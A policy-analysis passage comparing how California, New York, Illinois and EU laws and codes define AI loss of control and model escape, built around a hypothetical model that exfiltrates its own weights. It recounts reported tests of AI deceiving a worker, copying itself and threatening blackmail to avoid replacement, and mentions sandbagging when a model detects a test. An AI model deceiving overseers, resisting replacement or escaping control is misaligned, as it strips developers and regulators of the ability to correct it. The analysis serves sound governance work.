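A model's escape from its developer's control is much harder to write into law. The duty has to fall on the developer, even though it may have been careful. "Control" is ambiguous, since a model that ignores a single instruction has in some sense escaped control, and SB 53 doesn't define the word. The escape may do no immediate damage, and any later harm comes through steps that no drafter can list in advance. The developer may also be the only one who knows about the escape, so an enforcer can do little unless the law requires the developer to report it.

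California's drafters have used two methods to cover harmful behaviour by AI models. SB 1047 described a model's behaviour as if a person had done it, so a model that emptied bank accounts would be doing what the Penal Code calls theft. SB 53 uses this method too, but also names a model's escape from control directly, counting it only if it threatens as many deaths or as much damage as the bill requires for weapons-related harm.

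### SB 1047 and the autonomous crime

State Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harm", be able to shut their models down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

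The clause on autonomous conduct went through three versions in five months. In March 2024, it covered at least $500 million in damage by a model acting autonomously in a way "that would be criminal if done by a human", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). By June, the model's act had to amount to a "serious or violent felony" if a human did it "with the requisite mental state", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The version that passed in August required the model to act with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" instead of autonomously, and its act had to correspond to a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

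Criminal law usually depends on what the offender was thinking, but nobody can show a jury what an AI model intended. The drafters worked around this in the June text by imagining a human with a guilty mind in the model's place. The August text didn't mention a mental state for the model, but it left out offences that require no fault. It also gave courts something they could check, because a company's records may show who was supervising the model even if they can't show how "autonomous" it was.

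SB 1047 listed "escape of the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, among the safety incidents a developer would have to report, but its definition of critical harm didn't mention a model escaping. The bill's findings warned of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons but not of loss of control. Fortune (2024) described it as a bill against people using AI for "nefarious purposes". The Senate committee likewise focused on the harm such models could do "in the hands of malicious actors". But the Assembly committee opened its analysis with a letter from current and former AI company employees warning of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction".

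Amendments narrowed one of the bill's protections against loss of control. The Senate committee described the original "kill switch" as the ability to stop a model and all its copies "on all computers and storage devices". Developers of open models, which anyone can download, objected to being responsible for copies they couldn't control. The final text covered only models "controlled by a developer". That was a sensible response to the objection, but a developer doesn't control an escaped copy either, so the shutdown duty arguably no longer covered it.

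### The veto and the expert report

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe but objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost without considering where people used them. He also wanted a solution based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

He then convened the working group behind the June 2025 report that SB 53's findings cite. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for a July hearing, quotes the report at length. The group recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, that outsiders evaluate the models, that companies report incidents,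 and that the law protect whistleblowers. The group compared AI companies with tobacco and energy companies, which had known about the harm their products caused long before the public did.

The report grouped AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control together as risks with "unclear but growing evidence", whereas much of the federal testimony had treated weapons misuse as established and loss of control as speculative. It also advised legislators to consider marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what someone could already do with, for example, a search engine. That test suits weapons better than loss of control, because a search engine poses no loss-of-control risk to compare against.

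Wiener rewrote SB 53 within a month of the final report, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes. Before the rewrite, the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster.

### Three changes to the definition

| Text | Threshold | Autonomous conduct | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Mass casualties for weapons; $500 million for cyberattacks and autonomous crime | Acts that would be crimes if a human did them | Developer must guard against "escape of the model weights" |
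| SB 1047, as passed | Mass casualties; or $500 million for cyberattacks and autonomous crime | "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Reportable if it raises the risk of critical harm |
| RAISE Act, as passed | 100 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion | Automated crime | Reportable, in SB 1047's words |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | "limited human intervention" | "Evade the control of its large developer or user" |
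| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
| RAISE Act, as amended, and SB 315 | Virtually identical to SB 53 | Virtually identical to SB 53 | Virtually identical to SB 53 |

SB 53 lowered the number of victims from 100 to 50 but narrowed the definition in other ways. The July text covered any model that could "Conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The enacted law, in AGORA's copy, covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. The July definition would have covered a gang that uses a model to write malware and directs every step of the attack, but this part of the enacted definition does not.

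Another change makes it harder for harms from loss of control to count as catastrophic risks. The July text covered damage from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the enacted text covers only damage from "a single incident". If an escaped model stole $10 million from each of 200 companies over a year, the July text would have treated the $2 billion in thefts as one scheme. Under the enacted text, a court might treat them as 200 separate incidents, each far below the threshold. Yoshua Bengio warned US senators of a similar scenario in 2023, saying that an escaped system could support itself by fraud.

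The legislature also shortened the list of crimes. The July text covered every serious or violent felony, including arson. The enacted clause lists only murder, assault, extortion and theft. If an unsupervised model burned down a chemical plant, the harm would count only if it met the separate clause on evading control.

### New York and Illinois

New York borrowed from California twice. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, with a list of safety incidents taken almost word for word from California's vetoed SB 1047. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* quotes the entry on a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", which is identical to California's. The RAISE Act's harm threshold was higher than SB 1047's. ASIS International's *New York’s RAISE Act Would Require Security Protocols from Leading AI Developers*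 gives the New York threshold as death or injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The first version of the RAISE Act was also stricter than the final SB 53. It banned the deployment of models that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 had capped fines at 10 and 30 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, which comes to the same amounts if that computing power cost $100 million.

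Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and amendments then brought it closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definitions of catastrophic risk in all three states "virtually identical". New York's amended act also adopted California's term "critical safety incident" and, according to IRMI's account, requires incident reports to contain the same four items. New York kept some additions, including more detailed safety plans, wider access to incident reports and a dedicated office, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

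Illinois passed its bill too quickly for hearings to have had much effect on the definition. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that senators announced SB 315 on May 13, 2026, and modelled it on the California and New York laws. The Senate passed it 52 to 5, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that it had cleared both chambers by May 29. Schweikert also reports that industry lobbyists had urged lawmakers to build a de facto national standard. Companies that must comply in all three states would prefer a single definition.

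Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California's law in some respects. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first US law to require independent audits of large AI developers, which California had considered and dropped. The Illinois Senate Democrats say developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

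The California, New York and Illinois laws all name loss of control, but New York and Illinois largely reuse California's definition. The three laws are therefore not independent evidence of whether that risk gets dropped between testimony and law.

### An escape that hurts nobody

A hypothetical case can illustrate how SB 53 treats loss of control. Larkfield, an invented company with $2 billion in annual revenue, is using an unreleased frontier model for internal coding work. The model copies its own weights to a rented server outside the company. Engineers find the copy two days later, and it has harmed nobody.

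Larkfield first has to decide whether it faces a catastrophic risk. The model has evaded control by any ordinary reading, but the definition also requires a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Whether the model poses that risk may depend on how good it is at hacking. Larkfield makes this judgement itself, using thresholds it chose.

It must then determine whether the escape is a critical safety incident, which it would have to report to the state. The answer changed between July and September 2025.

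| Type of incident | July 2025 text | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised exfiltration of the model's weights | Reportable | Not reportable, because nobody died or was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Not reportable, because there was no harm | Not reportable, for the same reason |
| Loss of control | Not reportable without death, injury or financial damage | Not reportable without death or bodily injury |
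| Deceiving the developer | Reportable if the model deceived Larkfield | Reportable only if the deception also shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The July entry on exfiltration was probably meant for human thieves, but its wording wasn't limited to them, so it would have covered the escape of Larkfield's model. The first RAISE Act would also have covered it if the escape gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm.

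Under the enacted law, whether Larkfield must report the incident depends on how the model got out. SB 53 covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. If the model disguised the transfer as a routine backup, Larkfield may have to report it within 15 days. Larkfield has no such duty if the model used permissions that an engineer had left open, because that involved no deception. A company with weak security is therefore less likely to have to report an escape, since its model has fewer controls to get around.

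Larkfield would also be exempt if it had set up the whole episode as a test designed to provoke such behaviour. That exception makes sense because companies would otherwise have a reason to avoid such tests.

Some duties apply whether or not the escape is reportable. Larkfield must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. If it promised in the framework to keep coding agents off the open internet and failed to, it could owe up to $1 million. If the promise was vague, it may not have violated the framework. About every three months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can't make materially false statements about that risk, which could include a claim that none of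 its models had ever escaped.

If the escape posed a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, a Larkfield safety employee who reported it to the attorney general would be protected from retaliation. An outside tester who found the copy would not be protected, because the legislature removed contractors from the whistleblower section.

The act doesn't require Larkfield to find any other copies, switch off the one it found, warn the owner of the server, tell the public or stop using the model. If the escape counted as a critical safety incident and also created an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Larkfield would have to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

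### Where the wording came from

The clause on autonomous crime didn't come from hearings on SB 1047, because it was already in the March 2024 text that the California Senate Judiciary Committee took up on April 2. The most likely drafters are Wiener's office and the bill's three sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice). The sponsors were campaigning on this kind of risk, but the analyses contain no record of who drafted the clause.

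To show why safeguards like the bill's mattered, the California Senate committee quoted what Sam Altman of OpenAI had told the US Senate about testing models before release. It also quoted Bengio, who called the bill "a major step toward the requirements that I've recommended to legislators". Witnesses rarely connect their own advice to a bill so directly. But Bengio was endorsing a finished draft, so his statement shows that the bill matched his advice without establishing that his advice produced it. Still, the committee's use of these quotations suggests that a search limited to federal bills would miss some effects of a US Senate hearing.

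Letters to the committee had mixed results. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, argued that companies "should not be grading their own homework" and asked for independent audits. The Senate committee also suggested them, and the June text required audits from 2028. The institute also asked the bill's author to drop the $500 million threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crime, because nobody could reliably estimate such damage during early testing. The threshold stayed, though later versions added mass casualties as an alternative.

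The working group's report is the best-documented source for SB 53. It warned that capable systems might behave deceptively, including by "circumventing oversight mechanisms", a phrase that also appears in the law's rule on internal use. In a letter to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's sponsors said that the internal-use requirement directly mirrored the report's recommendations. They also traced the transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections to the report. They gave no source for the phrase about evading control in the July text. The report lists loss of control among its three risks, so it is a plausible source for the idea, though not for the wording.

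For the entry on deceiving the developer, legislators also had experiments that gave them specific behaviour to describe. In its analysis, the committee described a test in which GPT-4 told a human worker that it was a person with impaired vision so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to block bots. In another, a model due for replacement copied its code to the machine where its successor was to run. The committee also described a test in which Claude Opus 4, to avoid being replaced, threatened to expose an engineer's affair. In July the committee wrote that the model "blackmailed the engineer", but by September it had softened this to an "intent to blackmail".

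Some thresholds came from companies and committees. In July, the Assembly committee's amendments cut the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 and limited the law to developers with more than $100 million in revenue, a figure Anthropic had used in its proposal for transparency rules.

Testimony has the weakest claim to influence, even though SB 53's findings credit it. The July findings don't include the sentence about testimony from legislative hearings, which first appears after the late rewrite. Another finding became more cautious. In the July version, the legislature would have declared that there was "growing evidence" of catastrophic risks, including loss of control, but in the enacted law it declares that "there is concern" about them.

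### What the legislature cut

Industry groups attacked both the premise and the details of SB 1047. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Senate committee that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". The committee rejected this, citing the many AI company leaders who had signed a statement about the risk of extinction. But it agreed with the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies that the bill didn't clearly define which models it covered. By June, the bill used a $100 million cost threshold instead of a vague comparison with "state-of-the-art" models.

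With SB 53, the important concessions came at the end. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists thirteen ways in which the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". Several of them affect loss of control:

- Reports of some critical safety incidents became necessary only if somebody had come to harm.
- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
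- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from internal use. They now send confidential summaries to the state.

The July amendments would also have required developers to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the models they controlled. SB 1047 would have required them to have that ability, but the enacted law requires neither the ability nor the disclosure.

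The analysis doesn't identify who asked for each change. The opponents included Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose the bill unless the author amended it. These three groups argued against any threshold based on a company's size because small developers can also build dangerous models, and they cited the working group's caution against such thresholds. Yet the same round of amendments raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million. Either other opponents wanted the change, or the legislature made a concession that the bill's largest critics hadn't asked for.

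The three industry groups didn't get everything they wanted. They sought 60 days to fix violations, more flexible deadlines for incident reports, and penalties only for material failures. They still called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. The July amendments had given developers 30 days to correct a minor first violation, but in their September letter the groups complained that the bill no longer had any right to cure.

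Not all of the working group's recommendations became law either. It had favoured independent evaluation, and the Assembly committee had compared self-assessment to letting students mark their own exams. But people who commented on a draft of the report had warned that there were too few qualified AI auditors and no settled standards for them to apply. The committee had responded by delaying audits until 2030, which gave the profession more than four years to develop. Eight months after SB 53 became law, the Illinois legislature decided that audits could start before 2030.

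Anthropic supported SB 53, writing that it "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", which suggests the law required little change from leading developers. Anthropic also argued that companies might weaken their voluntary safety programmes under competitive pressure. If so, a law that holds them to current practice would still be useful.

In Illinois, a developer seems to have helped draft the law. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, reported that Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI, the state's emergency agency and Senate Republicans negotiated amendments to SB 315. The site said the amendments delayed the law from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that it created no civil liability. The enacted law takes effect in January 2027, so it can't include the full delay.

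### Did the states favour weapons over loss of control?

SB 53's text gives little support to the idea that legislators systematically leave out loss of control. Its definition of catastrophic risk treats a model escaping control the same way as a model helping to create a weapon. Its list of critical safety incidents covers loss of control more broadly than weapons misuse, because the only entry that doesn't require actual harm is the one about a model deceiving its developer. As in the federal FRONTIER Act, a weapons plot that police stop before anyone is hurt isn't a critical safety incident. An escape counts only if it causes death or injury, but the same condition applies when a spy steals a model's weights, so the legislature wasn't singling out escaped AI.

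The argument against SB 53 is that it is too weak. It requires a developer to write, publish and follow a plan, but the developer decides how demanding the plan is. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That dependence is a bigger problem for loss of control than for weapons, because outsiders would notice a chemical attack, while a model that escapes a company's servers may leave evidence only in the company's own logs.

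Waiting for injuries is also a bigger problem with loss of control than with weapons. Police and intelligence agencies already look for people trying to build weapons, and criminal law punishes the attempt. There is no comparable system for detecting escaped models, so harmless escapes are some of the best evidence regulators could get about whether the risk is real. Opponents had complained that there was too little evidence for loss of control to justify regulation, but the September amendments then removed a rule that would have helped collect it.

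On balance, these laws give loss of control about the same status as weapons misuse, but the duties attached to it are weak. The cuts reduced the burden on companies for all the risks, which looks more like ordinary bargaining over cost than opposition to regulating one risk.

Starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review doesn't cover "critical safety incident", so unless the legislature amends that definition separately, Larkfield could leave its model's escape unreported.

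## Expert evidence and systemic risk in the EU AI Act

Larkfield doesn't have to tell California that its model has copied itself to an outside server if nobody gets hurt and the model used no deception. Under the European Union's code of practice for the most capable AI models, it would have five days to report this. The code requires signatories to assess loss of control and sets no minimum number of deaths. But the code is voluntary. The AI Act, the binding 2024 law behind it, mentions the control of such models only in its preamble, and that wording appears to come from diplomatic documents rather than testimony.

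### How experts reach EU legislators

The European Commission usually collects outside views before it proposes a law. It published a white paper on AI in 2020, asked the public for comments, and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each worked out amendments. In Parliament, lead members called rapporteurs draft the amendments and negotiate on Parliament's behalf. Negotiators from the three institutions settled the differences in closed meetings known as trilogues.

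A parliamentary committee can hold a hearing with experts when it considers this essential to its work, according to the European Parliament's *Hearings*. The political groups help decide who speaks. In March 2025 the constitutional affairs committee invited the law professor Alberto Alemanno to a hearing on electoral law, in a letter saying that the groups' coordinators had endorsed the choice. The committee then withdrew the invitation, as The Good Lobby's *How the EU Parliament selects its experts* recounts. (Alemanno founded The Good Lobby, so this is one side's account.)

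Most contact with legislators happens outside hearings. *Deliberative layering* (Coen, Lehmann and Katsaitis, 2021) surveyed members of the 2014–2019 European Parliament about how often different groups contacted their offices at each stage of a law. Think tanks and consultancies got in touch well before other groups, while lobbyists for public constituencies dominated the final stages. Ban and colleagues found a similar pattern in the US House, where researchers make up a larger share of witnesses before there is a bill. The AI Act's early stage came before the release of ChatGPT, when few legislators had reason to think about a model escaping human control.

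Parliament also decided in June 2020 to set up a special committee on AI (Niestadt, 2022). The committee had to examine AI's effect on the EU economy and other countries' approaches to the technology (Pingen, 2022). Its final report, adopted in March 2022, called for AI to be human-centric and compatible with fundamental rights. The official summary of the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022) opens with a global race for economic and technological advantage. The report was not binding, but the committee's chair, Dragoș Tudorache, became one of the two rapporteurs for the AI Act and could bring what he had learned to the negotiations.

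### General-purpose AI enters the Act

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. Software that screens job applicants would face strict rules, while a spam filter would face almost none. A model that can write both a cover letter and a computer virus has no single intended use, and the proposal had no rules for it. The subtitle of *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compares adding such models later to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

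On March 21, 2022, the day before the special committee adopted its report, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute spoke by video at a parliamentary hearing on the Act. The draft under discussion would have exempted general-purpose systems. According to *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022), Tegmark asked Parliament to apply the Act's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements to these systems.

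At the time, Tegmark argued mostly about who should be responsible. He compared the draft to a rule that made an aircraft company liable for a crash but not the firm that built the engine. Science Times' *Artificial Intelligence Act in Europe Have Fails to Consider Powerful AI Systems* (2022) reports that Stuart Russell agreed. Russell reasoned that a few large vendors hold the data and design information needed to check a model, while the thousands of small European businesses that build on it don't. This is a good argument for regulating models even if loss of control is impossible. Russell has since warned members of Parliament that "we are on a trajectory towards" loss of control, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*.

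Two months after the hearing, France, which then chaired the Council, proposed adding general-purpose AI to the Act. *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) presents this as France backing a position the institute had advocated since 2021. The institute's year of lobbying is a likelier influence than one video appearance, because the hearing took place in Parliament and the Council moved first. Other groups may have pressed for the same change.

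Parliament's two lead committees included general-purpose AI in the version they passed in May 2023. Jones (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, again noted that this matched the institute's 2021 paper. ChatGPT had been public for six months by then, and legislators no longer needed an expert to explain general-purpose models to them.

### Companies and governments push back

OpenAI argued in a 2022 paper for EU officials that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, and that the risk depended on how customers used it. This argument works fairly well for discrimination in hiring but badly for loss of control, which can begin before a model has any customers.

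The strongest objection from governments came in November 2023, well into the trilogues, when France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing untested binding rules for the underlying models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", initially without penalties. By then France had reversed much of its May 2022 position. The leaders of Mistral, a promising French AI company, and Germany's Aleph Alpha also opposed strict rules for models.

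*The European Union's AI Act*, an academic chapter on the law's origins, describes the Act as a turn away from non-binding ethics codes and industry self-regulation. The proposal would have reversed that turn. Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding duties, and the agreement they reached with the Council in December 2023 includes both enforceable duties for providers of the most capable models and a code of practice to spell out how to meet them.

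### Where the words on control came from

Article 3(65) of the Act defines a "systemic risk" as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of their "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to public security, or to society at large. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for instance from a model to the products built on it.

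The Act's definition of systemic risk doesn't mention weapons or control. Recital 110, one of the 180 numbered paragraphs of reasoning that precede the articles, lists examples of risks that "international approaches" have identified. They include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models.

Most of that list can be traced through the G7 to voluntary promises that several AI companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023, the month Bengio and Russell testified to the US Senate. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to test whether models make it easier to carry out "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". The G7 governments adapted this list that October for their *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing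 Advanced AI Systems* and dropped the comma after "design". Recital 110 omits the same comma and gives the G7's seven risks in the same order.

| Text | Weapons wording | Self-copying | Human control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | "design, acquisition, or use" | Yes | No entry |
| G7 code, October 2023 | "design acquisition, or use" | Yes, and training other models | No entry |
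| Recital 110, 2024 | "design acquisition, or use" | Yes, and training other models | "unintended issues of control" |

The recital's wording on control has a different source, probably the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU issued at a British summit on November 1, 2023. Fortune (2023) quotes the declaration's phrase "alignment with human intent", which also appears in the recital.

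The wording cannot have come from the committee hearings, because Parliament's committees voted in May 2023, five months before the G7 list existed. Negotiators must have added it during or after the autumn trilogues. Scientists who worried about loss of control may well have influenced the Bletchley text, but any such influence came through a summit, so a search limited to parliamentary transcripts would miss it.

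### Recitals, articles and annexes

It matters legally which part of the Act contains a risk.

| Part | What it contains | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recital 110 | Examples, including control and self-copying | Guides interpretation; creates no duty |
| Article 3(65) | Definition of systemic risk | Sets the scope of the duties |
| Article 55 | Duties to evaluate models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect against cyberattack | Binding, with fines |
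| Annexes XI and XIII | Required documentation; criteria for designating a model, including its autonomy | Binding; the Commission can update them |
| Code of Practice | Loss of control, defined and with detailed steps | Voluntary way of showing compliance |

Courts use recitals to interpret articles that have more than one possible meaning, although recitals impose no obligations of their own, as the unofficial guide *Recitals* explains. Suppose a company leaves loss of control out of its risk assessment, arguing that it is too speculative to count as "reasonably foreseeable". Article 55 alone wouldn't settle the matter, but the Commission could cite Recital 110 to argue that the legislature had this kind of risk in mind.

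On the five-step scale, loss of control is at step 1 by name. It also falls within a step 4 duty, but only if the definition of systemic risk covers it. California's SB 53 names the risk in its definitions, which leaves less room to dispute whether it is covered. The EU duty is more demanding, however, because Article 55 requires companies to reduce systemic risks, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to publish a plan and follow it.

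### The scientists who wrote the code

Yoshua Bengio, who warned US senators in 2023 about losing control of AI, later helped write the EU's rules on that risk. The Commission appointed him and eight others as chairs and vice-chairs for the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. Bengio led the working group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the one on governance.

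The chairs drafted the chapter over nine months, with participants commenting on successive versions. The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) gave participants a separate section for comments on the draft's list of systemic risks, which already included loss of control. No public record shows which chair or participant wrote the final definition, but drafting the code or commenting on it is a much more direct way to shape rules than testifying before a committee.

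The final chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible causes such as deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. Loss of control is one of four risks that companies must always assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

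The first draft of the Code of Practice, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside loss of control. The final version mentions discrimination only as one of many examples for companies to consider when they look for further risks, along with privacy, the environment and concentration of power. A company that concludes its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination can stop there, but it can't do that with loss of control. This is the opposite of what one would expect if legislators and officials always favoured harms that had already happened.

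### What a company has to do about loss of control

A company that signs the chapter commits itself to the following process before it releases a model:

1. It writes a safety framework explaining how it will assess and reduce risks, and gives the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, an unredacted copy.
2. It describes scenarios in which people could lose control of the model.
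3. It tests the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art, including open-ended tests meant to find unexpected behaviour, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the tests. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.
5. It sends the AI Office a report with its reasons, its test results and at least five random samples from each relevant test. For its most capable models, it normally updates the report every six months.

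The fourth step has the greatest potential to stop a release. The company must define measurable risk levels, including at least one the model hasn't reached. For loss of control, Larkfield might choose three levels: a model that can copy itself when an engineer explains how, one that can work out how on an unguarded network, and one that can do it despite monitoring. Its framework must describe the safeguards needed at each level and estimate when a future model will reach the next one.

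Larkfield chooses the risk levels and decides what is acceptable. It has to justify both to the AI Office, which is a stricter requirement than SB 53 imposes, but the code sets no level that every company must treat as too dangerous. Companies must base the levels on what a model can do, and may also consider what it tends to do. Focusing on capability makes sense for weapons, since some user will probably try anything a model can help with. But for loss of control, a very capable model that reliably accepts shutdown may be safer than a weaker one that resists it.

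Samwald and colleagues anticipated that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem the 2025 US Senate bill leaves unresolved. Their definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. Companies must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, to versions with the fewest safeguards, and to the models' written reasoning where it exists.

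The code also covers the company's own organisation. One way to comply is to put an executive with no responsibility for research or products in charge of monitoring risk. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which offers a checklist for assigning these responsibilities.

### Larkfield's escaped model in Europe

Suppose Larkfield has signed the code and sells other models in Europe. Its model's escape is what Samwald and colleagues call "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", meaning that the weights left secure storage without authorisation. They list this as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a company must report within five days of learning that its model was involved, whether the model tricked someone or used permissions an engineer had left open. Larkfield must describe the chain of events and its response,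 then send updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the problem.

Larkfield's lawyers would have two possible defenses. The first is that the company never released the model. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies should not assume this puts a model outside the Act. The code also covers development before release.

The lawyers' better argument relies on the Act's definition of a "serious incident", which requires an outcome such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption to infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law. An escape that hurts nobody may not qualify. Under the code, the Act's definitions prevail over the code's own terms where the two conflict. The Commission could reply that the code lists self-exfiltration and that signatories agreed to interpret the code in light of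 its purpose. The outcome is uncertain because the legislature left this kind of event out of the statute.

### What a code can add and lose

The code can cover dangers that legislators didn't know about when they wrote the Act. In September 2024, after the Act had become law, OpenAI released its first model that reasons at length before answering. By July 2025 the code required companies to tell the AI Office about changes that affect their safeguards. One example it gave was a model whose reasoning becomes harder for people to read. The Act could hardly have included that example, and amending a statute takes years.

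Drafters can also remove things from a code more easily than from a statute. The chairs' *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the performance indicators that would have made compliance easier to measure, and told participants not to expect them back. The draft had 16 commitments on systemic risk and the final version has ten, partly because the drafters merged some. The drafters also took discrimination off the main list without a vote in Parliament.

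Companies don't have to sign the code, and signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The reporting rule on harmless escapes gives that complaint some basis. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with Article 55. It can use its own method if it shows the Commission that the method is adequate.

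For loss of control, moving the detail into a code has done more good than harm so far. The statute has only a vague phrase in a recital, while the code has a definition, mandatory tests and a deadline for reporting escapes. This result depended heavily on the people the Commission chose to draft the code. Future drafters who agreed with NVIDIA's William Dally that uncontrollable AI is science fiction could remove loss of control from the code's list of risks, and nothing in the Act's articles would stop them. Putting the list's four risks in an annex to the Act would give them firmer legal protection while still letting the details change.

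### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment that also introduced the ban on nudification apps, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including hiring software, until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. It did not delay the rules on loss of control, so these are in force while many of the EU's AI-specific rules on discrimination are not.

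The system faced an early test in July 2026, just before enforcement began, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face from a test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, the Act's other rapporteur, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. OpenAI had signed the code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cyberattacks. The AI Office may have received a confidential report without Benifei's knowledge, but he wanted the office to use its powers more actively.

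The AI Office has limited staff, with 36 people in its evaluation unit when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. On August 24 the office sent model providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. He describes the requests as less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in these matters, and he had found the office very cooperative during the year before enforcement.

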